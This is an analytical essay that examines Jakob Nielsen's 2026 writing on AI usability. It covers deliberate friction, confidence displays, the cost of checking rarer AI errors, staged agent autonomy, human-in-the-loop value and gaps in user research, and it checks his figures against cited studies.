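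Nielsen spent decades removing delays, but he recommends deliberate friction here because AI answers look so authoritative that people skip the thinking. He would keep routine jobs such as sorting spam free of friction and add more as the stakes rise and the action becomes harder to reverse. A $500 transfer needs a careful check in a personal banking app, he writes, but is negligible for a corporate finance system. That holds for a single payment, but a company also needs limits on totals, because an agent with the wrong bank details for a supplier could make 400 such transfers and lose $200,000.

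Nielsen wants the interface to direct people's attention by color-coding the AI's confidence and flagging weakly sourced data. He thinks explaining what would change a recommendation, such as a deadline two days later, often helps more than showing a general confidence score.

He would also give an agent more autonomy in stages. It first drafts, then prepares actions, then carries out low-risk ones, and touches high-stakes systems only after it has proved reliable. Proving reliability takes a longer record than people might expect. By a standard rule of thumb, an agent that has made 100 payments without an error could still have a true error rate of about 3%, and it takes about 300 error-free payments to rule out a rate above 1%. The record also includes only the errors that somebody noticed, and it may not apply to the next version of the model.

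Nielsen wants an agent to give the user a receipt after it acts. A run contract sets the terms in advance, and the receipt lists what the agent changed, which systems it touched, what it assumed and what the user can still undo. In the September 11 roundup, Nielsen called undo "the user's escape hatch", and on October 12 he wrote that it needs rethinking for AI. Restoring a deleted paragraph is easy, but an agent may have sent an email, booked a ticket and edited a shared document, each in a different system, and the email cannot be unsent. Even where undo works, people have to spot the mistake in time.

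### How much people check now

On August 24, Nielsen reported that workers delegate whole tasks to AI but rarely review the output, and called the unedited work "a quality time bomb". His source was Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), an Ipsos survey of 1,106 employed adults in July. Of the AI outputs they described, respondents used 66% unchanged or with minor edits and heavily reworked or redid only 5%.

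But the survey asked about editing, not reviewing. Someone can read a draft closely and change nothing because it is good. Only 6% of outputs went into use unchanged, so about 60% had minor edits, and whoever made those edits had presumably read at least part of the text. "Whole tasks" is also an overstatement, because AI usually helped with part of a task. It did all or nearly all of the work for 10% of people who design software, and for less than 7% of people in each of the other nine tasks.

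Nielsen is probably right that people tend not to check AI output, though. Vorvoreanu, who leads a UX research team at Microsoft, summarized the company's internal research in *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI* (2024). The research found that people are not inclined to verify AI output and that many find it difficult. In response to the survey, Nielsen recommended making review easier and skipping it for some low-risk tasks, because scolding people doesn't work.

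People notice some errors without a formal review. On September 14, Nielsen reported that half of AI conversations include a breakdown, and concluded that designers should give recovery more attention. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations, found that users actively tried to deal with friction in 78.7% of the conversations where it occurred. The outcome was productive in 81.5% of conversations where they challenged the AI's reasoning, 80.3% where they asked for something simpler and 76.8% where they corrected a factual error. Rewording the same request worked less well.

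AI models did much worse on a benchmark called UXBench. UX Tigers reported in July that they recovered only about 12% of the time when a user complained outright, for example that the AI wasn't answering the question. The two studies measure different things, but the gap may also exist because users who complain say that something is wrong without saying what to fix, as they would in a correction. If so, buttons for common corrections, such as "this fact is wrong", could help people who would otherwise just complain or rephrase. Nielsen adds that users should be able to reverse a retry, since a second attempt may overwrite good work.

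None of this helps when an error goes unnoticed. On September 18, Nielsen called for AI to show the context, sources and rules behind its answers. Sources let people check an answer, but may also make them feel they don't need to. Vorvoreanu points out that citations make an AI answer look like a research paper, which suggests a rigor it may not have. Even checking every link may not reveal what the AI left out. Vorvoreanu finds the usual warning that AI content may be incorrect only partly useful, because it doesn't cover important omissions.

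The same September roundup covered *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-AI Interaction*, in which Wang and colleagues had 30 people complete 600 sessions with AI tools, some of which learned from earlier corrections. In data visualization, one version's first drafts went from meeting 77% of the grading criteria to 87%. People may check more willingly if they don't have to fix the same mistake twice. Nielsen warned that people sometimes accept a result only because changing it is too much trouble. An AI that learns from their edits could then learn the flaws that tired reviewers let through.

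### As errors become rarer

In February 2025 Nielsen calculated that hallucinations had declined by 28% a year. On October 5, 2026, he reported that errors on accounting tasks were halving every five months, a much faster improvement. The data came from Barton of Mercor, who gave four month-end accounting tasks to 12 licensed accountants. Without AI, the accountants met 37% of the grading criteria, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 met all of them, at $0.21 per criterion compared with $10.35 for a human.

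Nielsen took the trend from a chart in Barton's article. The best model of its time missed 96% of the criteria in May 2024, 46% in April 2025, 12% in February 2026 and none in July 2026. The fall from 96% to 12% is three halvings in 21 months, or one every seven months. Nielsen's five-month halving time fits only the later part of that period, and repeated halving would never reach the zero recorded in July 2026. Halving every seven months would mean an annual drop of about 70%, compared with Nielsen's 81%. Four tasks are also a small basis for a general error rate, and a missed criterion may be an omission rather than a hallucination, so the comparison with his earlier 28% is only rough.

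Fewer errors are good news, but they make each remaining one more expensive to find. To take an invented example, suppose an AI writes 100 drafts and a person needs three minutes to check each one. That takes five hours. If 4% of the drafts contain an error, the person spends 75 minutes for each error found. At 2%, the same five hours turn up two errors, at 150 minutes each. And this assumes a perfect checker. In general:

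*minutes per error found = minutes per check ÷ (error rate × share of errors caught)*

If the checker catches only half the errors at the 2% rate, finding one takes the full five hours. When error rates halve every five months, the time needed to find an error doubles every five months unless checking gets faster.

On October 16, Nielsen wrote that checking AI's work is becoming a burden. In Epoch AI's survey, roughly one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before, though not necessarily because of checking. Nielsen Norman Group's *AI in UX*, a 2026 survey of the UX profession, found that AI saves time on nearly every task but that unreliable output reduces the gains. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* describes a Boston Consulting Group study of 1,488 workers that linked overseeing AI to mental fatigue, more errors and thoughts of quitting.

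On October 2, Nielsen went further and wrote that asking users to watch AI carefully is "doomed to failure". Others had reached similar conclusions. Vorvoreanu cites the argument that generative AI requires ordinary people to show the vigilance once expected only of professionals such as airline pilots. In medicine, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) warned against relying on doctors' watchfulness to make AI safe. Better AI may even make people less watchful. Harvard D3 describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which people with a weaker AI learned its faults and compensated for them, while those with a better one worked faster and delegated more.

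"Doomed" is still too strong. In the Sidekick experiment, a better display roughly halved the errors left in an agent's work, even though people were busy with something else. Nielsen's confidence colors and friction are likewise meant to help people catch errors without staying alert the whole time.

### Testing confidence displays and friction

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes an experiment in which nurses rated their concern about patients, some of whom were emergencies, with and without AI predictions. Their score reflected how much more concern they showed for emergency patients than for the others. When the predictions were most correct, the nurses did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse, and a fall of 100% means they no longer told the two groups apart. Adding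 annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that people will catch a bad prediction once they have more information about it.

Research on radiologists bears more directly on confidence. In a November 2025 interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the researchers explained why AI help didn't improve radiologists' accuracy on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. When the AI was confident, especially that a patient did not have the condition, seeing its assessment made the radiologists more accurate. When the AI was uncertain, they did worse with its assessment than without it.

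Nielsen wants the interface to mark uncertain results so that people concentrate on them. The radiologists' errors suggest that this is not enough, because the AI's guess can do harm in those same cases. It may be better to send uncertain cases to a person and hide the guess until that person has made a judgment. Harvard D3 mentions a design of this kind, in which people must engage with the problem before seeing the AI's answer.

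It would also be more useful friction than a countdown. A three-second delay may stop an accidental click, but people can simply wait for the button to light up without checking anything. Nielsen reports no test of the countdown. Vorvoreanu's team reviewed the research on overreliance and found some promise in "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before they accept an answer. But she warns that many remedies can increase overreliance instead. In the roofer's case, the app could ask the user to type the amount from the invoice before it shows the AI's figure. That would catch a misread number, but the user would have to do some of the work the AI was supposed to save.

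### Fewer humans in the loop

All these remedies assume that a person's judgment improves the result. Nielsen denied this for much analytical work in *When Humans Add Negative Value* (2025), published four months before *Intent by Discovery*. He wrote that the "human in the loop" model "must die or be drastically reduced" because people often make AI's results worse. He thought creative work still benefited from collaboration, but expected the human part to shrink there too. He argued that people should set goals and strategy and let the better AI systems work without interference. On November 16, 2026, he said more bluntly that combining AI and humans produces no synergy and that AI alone is often best.

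Good evidence supports part of this. An analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, summarized by MIT Sloan, found that humans with AI did better on average than humans alone but no better than AI alone. In Barton's accounting study, accountants working with Claude took 15 times as long as Claude alone and were slightly less accurate. In two sessions, an accountant's intervention led Claude to replace a correct figure with a wrong one, which the accountant then accepted. Nielsen concludes that an AI should recheck its work when users doubt it and keep its answer if it was right. So the AI was partly at fault, and a better one might have benefited from the same questions.

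An average also hides differences in how people take part. Fortune (2026) describes a field experiment with 244 consultants using GPT-4, in which "human in the loop" covered three very different ways of working, with different effects on performance and skills. Deciding only whether to keep or abolish human involvement is therefore too crude.

Reserving checks for actions that people can't reverse would largely reconcile Nielsen's two positions. If the user's time is worth $40 an hour, a three-minute check of the $500 transfer costs $2. If the transfer can't be reversed, a check that always catches the error pays off when the chance of a mistake is above 0.4%. If the bank can reverse it and a mistake costs only $10 in trouble, the chance has to be above 20%. By this reasoning, designers should drop most routine checks, as Nielsen wants, but keep the check before an irreversible payment.

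The value of human approval also depends on what the person has to decide. Approval is useful when it concerns wishes, permission or facts the AI doesn't have. An AI may be better than the user at adding up a roofer's invoice, but only the user knows whether the roofer finished the job. Asking an accountant to redo sums that the AI gets right more often than the accountant adds little, and software can do many such checks more cheaply.

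The rule works less well when harm doesn't come from a single action. A wrong figure in a report is easy to change until someone bases a budget on it, and an important omission may never trigger an approval screen. Work like this is also the hardest to hand over completely. Nielsen (2026) argues in *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?* that AI masters tasks in order of how easily someone can verify the results. If he is right, the work that still needs human judgment will increasingly be the work that takes longest to check. A person who approves only the last step has to rely on the AI's account of the earlier ones.

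## August 2026: the case for studying how people use AI

User research can study how well people check an AI's work and what would help them. Nielsen has complained since 2023 that AI companies do too little of this research.

### Six designers at OpenAI

In September 2023, Nielsen tried to measure the neglect by searching LinkedIn for UX and design staff at AI companies. OpenAI had 6 among 1,122 employees, or 0.5%. Midjourney had none among 86, and the video company Runway had 5 among 95. He argued that UX and design staff should make up at least 10% of employees at such companies, because nobody yet knew how to fit AI to human needs.

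LinkedIn counts people by what they write in their profiles, and Nielsen acknowledged that his percentages could be off by a few tenths. The staff total seems to have been further off, since The Information put OpenAI's staff at 770 in 2023, up from 375 in February. Six designers among 770 people is 0.8%, and Nielsen's 10% standard would have required 77, so the shortfall was too large to be a counting error. But that standard was only his opinion, and job titles don't show how much user research a company does, because engineers may run user tests and some designers may never meet a user.

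Nielsen kept up the demand in *AI Scaling Laws 4 & 5* (2025), arguing that the next gains in AI would probably depend on adding engineers and designers. Current staff counts are hard to find, but OpenAI clearly has more designers than it did. In August 2026 it was advertising for a manager to lead "eight or more product designers" on consumer growth, more than Nielsen had found in the whole company. According to *OpenAI’s Head of Design* in Lenny's Newsletter, Ian Silber has led the company's product design for three years, which means he started at about the time of Nielsen's count.

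Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that job advertisements show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs. They give no figure for design. Sales and related work made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI. Within that category, jobs helping customers adopt AI had grown in a year from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson take this as a sign that customers struggle to make full use of the products. Some of these jobs may exist to make up for poor usability, though others will involve technical integration that any large customer needs.

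More designers don't necessarily mean more user research. Jenny Wen, head of design for Claude, says in *The design process is dead. Here's what's replacing it* (2026) that the process designers learned is "basically dead" and that mock-ups now take up far less of their work. Another OpenAI job advertisement favors "early validation and continuous refinement" over waiting for perfection. Releasing early brings in feedback, but mostly from people who keep using the product, while those who gave up have more to say about what is wrong with it.

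### The mid-year scorecard

On July 2, 2026, in *2026 AI and UX Predictions*, Nielsen (2026) graded the 18 predictions he had made in January. A grade of 50% meant a prediction was on schedule, and the average was 63%. He gave 78% each to his predictions about agents and about AI that combines text, sound and pictures, and 77% to his prediction about better editing of AI images. He concluded that AI was developing faster than expected while usability "still lags terribly behind". He blamed AI laboratories' "tech-centric cultures", which he said undervalue design research.

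The grades don't show that lag. Nielsen gave 62%, which is ahead of schedule, to his prediction that UX would become the main difference between competing AI products. His prediction about interfaces that AI generates for each user got 47%, barely behind schedule. He set every grade himself, and none of them measures how well people can use a product. His verdict on usability may still be right, but it is a judgment that user studies could test.

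### Seventy-six questions

In *76 Open Research Questions in AI Usability*, published on August 5, Nielsen called AI "the biggest uncontrolled experiment in the history of computing". Billions of people are changing how they write, search, decide and learn, using tools that companies released before anyone had studied how people would use them. A controlled experiment would compare them with a group that had no AI, but this is getting harder because people who have never tried AI are becoming scarce.

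Nielsen wrote mainly for students. He sorted the questions by the resources each study would need, from school projects to research that only AI laboratories could do, and again by what designers would learn from the answers:

| Group | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and verification | 17 | Does trust recover after the AI makes a serious error? |
| Research methods | 15 | Where can simulated users stand in for real ones? |
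| Discoverability | 10 | Do beginners click on suggested prompts? |
| Fit between task and interface | 10 | When do people choose AI over a search engine? |
| Mental models | 6 | What do users believe the AI remembers about them? |
| Articulation | 6 | What do people try after a misunderstanding, and what works? |
| Change over time | 6 | Do novices who lean on AI lose their skills? |
| Range of users | 6 | What difficulties do people over 70 have? |

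Trust is the largest group because Nielsen thinks AI differs most from older software in the gap between the fluency and reliability of its output. The group is also broad and includes whether an attractive interface makes an answer more believable and whether people accept a first draft just because it is there.

### Four studies and what they would settle

Nielsen leaves the design of the studies to the researchers, but he sketches one for the line "AI can make mistakes" that chatbots display. Ten people would use a product for 15 minutes and then say what the line was. If none of them remembered it, as many as about 26% of all users still might, but designers would know that most people miss it. They could then stop treating the line as a safeguard and put warnings next to doubtful claims. Memory is an imperfect measure because people can forget the line and still distrust AI. A stronger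 test would show the line to only half the participants and compare how often each half checks an answer.

To find out whether people catch errors, researchers would have to plant some. They would record what share of the errors people notice, how often people doubt correct statements, and what makes them check. Participants shouldn't know the study is about errors, or they will be more alert than usual. A company could use the results to decide which errors it can rely on users to catch. If people caught most wrong dates but few omissions, for instance, the product would need another safeguard against omissions.

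Reasoning models can take minutes to answer, so Nielsen asks whether his response-time limits still hold when people believe the AI is thinking. The experiment that delayed chatbot answers by up to 20 seconds didn't measure attention. A new study could vary both the delay and what the screen shows, then record when people switch to something else and how long they need to get back into the task. If a visible account of the AI's reasoning held their attention for a minute, designers could keep them on the page that long. If people still left after 10 seconds, the product should let them do something else and notify them when the answer is ready.

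The fourth question concerns Nielsen's own best-known advice, which is to test a design with five users. It goes back to a formula he published with Thomas Landauer in 1993:

*share of problems found = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Here *p* is the chance that one user reveals a given problem, and *n* is the number of users. Their average *p* was 31%, so five users would find about 84% of the problems. But this assumes the product behaves the same way for everyone. If an AI shows a fault in only one session out of five, *p* for that fault drops to 6.2%. Five users would then find it only 27% of the time, and it would take 29 users to get back to 84%.

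Nielsen also asks how many times each person should try the task. If the same 31% of people had trouble whenever the fault appeared, five people making five attempts each would find it 69% of the time, compared with 80% for 25 people making one attempt each. Recruiting more people works better than adding attempts, but it costs more. Companies could use the answer to decide how large a test they need before a release. Several of Nielsen's other proposals use only five or ten people, which is enough for faults that appear every time but not for rare ones.

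Other standard methods may need changes too. In a think-aloud test, participants say what they are thinking while they work, which may interfere with writing a prompt more than with clicking. In a 90-day diary study of a product that changes every week, researchers can't easily tell whether the users changed or the product did.

### How much research exists

Nielsen ends his article by saying that "almost no user research is being done" on AI's impact and design. Taken literally, this is wrong, and much of the evidence against it comes from his own newsletter. He asks in the article what share of AI answers get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A month earlier, he had reported that UXBench found such feedback on 0.40% of 400,000 turns in real conversations. He also writes that humanlike features are "tested nowhere". Three weeks after the article, he reported an experiment with 900 people in which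 a humanlike avatar reduced trust in an AI agent. On September 7, he reported research on how users think of AI, another of his open questions.

Earlier in the article, he makes a more defensible claim, that solid studies of real users doing real tasks are scarce. Shome, Krishnan and Das had published one such study, *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, in September 2025. They reviewed how companies marketed 102 agents and sorted the advertised uses into operating other software, creating documents, and finding or analyzing information. They then watched 31 people each try two of three tasks, with 20 minutes per task. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a talk, and budgeting $2,000 for personal or professional development. Participants used OpenAI's Operator or its competitor Manus. None had used an agent before, though 20 used generative AI daily or almost daily.

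The researchers had chosen easy tasks, and people generally completed them, but five barriers got in the way:

- **Unclear abilities:** people didn't know what the agents could do, and some hesitated to send a prompt for fear of starting a long, useless run.
- **Unearned trust:** Operator asked people to sign in to Google Slides before it had shown them any work.
- **One style of collaboration:** some people wanted to help design every slide and others wanted only the result, but the agents didn't adapt.
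- **Too much communication:** people had to spell out complicated preferences and then face long activity logs, which one participant called "non-stop spewing".
- **Blindness to their own limits:** Operator got stuck on slide-making websites that it couldn't control.

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error. Operator generally froze without an error message, and some people blamed themselves. This breaks two of Nielsen's ten heuristics, on system status and help with errors. Even so, people rated the agents highly. Average scores on a standard 0-to-100 usability questionnaire ranged from 69.2 for making slides with Operator to 90.6 for making them with Manus. Participants gave generous ratings even when they hadn't finished the task, which Shome and colleagues attribute partly to novelty. That supports Nielsen's preference for hard data over users' impressions.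 The study is better at showing what goes wrong than how often, because the sample was small and 25 of the participants had a university degree.

Experts have difficulties too. In 2026, Nielsen Norman Group studied people who use Claude every day for substantial professional work. According to its article *The 3 Roles of Context for AI Agents*, all of them had put together a "context library", where the agent can find information that isn't in the prompt. Such a library can include databases and live connections as well as files. For a research report, the library might contain general rules for good reports, the data for that particular report, and recent emails from the client.

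Nielsen Norman Group's *Context Libraries* reports that the participants put more effort into these libraries than into their prompts, but rarely edited the files and often couldn't find them. Many files no longer matched how the participants worked. They had learned what to do mainly from posts on X and Reddit and from their own experiments. Part of the articulation barrier has moved from the prompt to the files behind it. An outdated file can do more damage than a bad prompt because it may affect many later tasks without the user noticing. Nielsen Norman Group, which sells a course on the subject, expects less expert users to have even more trouble. That is plausible, but the study couldn't test it because its participants were experts.

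### Research on outdated models

On August 28 Nielsen made a stronger complaint, that academic research on AI users describes obsolete AI. The CHI 2026 conference, a leading venue for research on how people use computers, published 1,702 papers. He had two AI agents pick out 55 that looked promising. Only 9% of these used a frontier-level model such as GPT-5, and almost two-thirds relied on models two to four years old. Nielsen (2025) had made the same objection to a review of AI empathy that covered only ChatGPT 3.5 and 4. The CHI figures come from a small, AI-selected sample (9% of 55 is five papers), so they may not hold for the whole conference.

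How much it matters that a study used an old model depends on the finding. If an old model matched human experts, a newer one probably does too, but an old model's failure is weak evidence about current ones. Findings about people should last longer. From the same papers, Nielsen reports that people relied too much on AI advisers that all agreed, and that a single dissenting adviser restored their judgment. He notes that this repeats Asch's classic result on conformity in groups. He also draws five broad conclusions from the 55 papers, so he evidently doesn't think the old models make the papers worthless.

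The agents that Shome and colleagues tested are also out of date, and newer ones may freeze less often. But the Claude users of 2026 still had to work out for themselves what their agent needed from them, so better models haven't removed that barrier. Nielsen proposes that researchers repeat published studies with newer models to learn which findings still hold, and that they always report the model, date and settings they used.

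### What the laboratories know

Nielsen reserves ten questions for the AI laboratories because answering them requires millions of conversations or experiments on live products. He says the laboratories publish only "a thin trickle" of what they have, and outsiders can't know how much research they keep private.

Some of the published work is substantial. Anthropic analyzed real sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, and counted a session as successful only if there was evidence of success, such as passing tests. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. This partly answers Nielsen's question about whether software can measure success on a large scale, although programming is an easy case because the tests already exist. In a separate experiment, Anthropic quizzed 52 mostly junior software engineers on concepts they had used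 minutes before. Those who had worked with AI scored 17% lower than those who had coded by hand.

Nielsen also wants to know whether people get better at prompting over the years. In the Claude Code data, the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half in seven months, but the models were improving too. Anthropic could separate the two causes by comparing new and experienced users of the same model in the same week. If experienced users did no better, the improvement probably came from the model. Better results could mean that they had learned from practice or, like Copilot's heavy users, had been different from the start.

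Nielsen reported that OpenAI and researchers from Columbia and Wharton studied AI use at work by linking more than 17 million messages from over 1,500 organizations to workers' roles. Early-career employees sent about 13 more messages a week than executives. These message counts show who uses AI most, but they don't measure whether it helped them.

Outsiders can do some of this work with public chat logs, as the study of users' prompting habits did. But only the company behind a commercial product can shorten the answers or switch off the memory for a random half of its users and compare the results. It can also follow the same accounts after a serious error to see whether people check more, use the AI less or leave. Even these data have gaps, because a person who abandons a conversation may have given up or found what they needed. People also check answers in other programs, where the company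 can't see them. To tell these cases apart, the company would have to watch some of its users at work.
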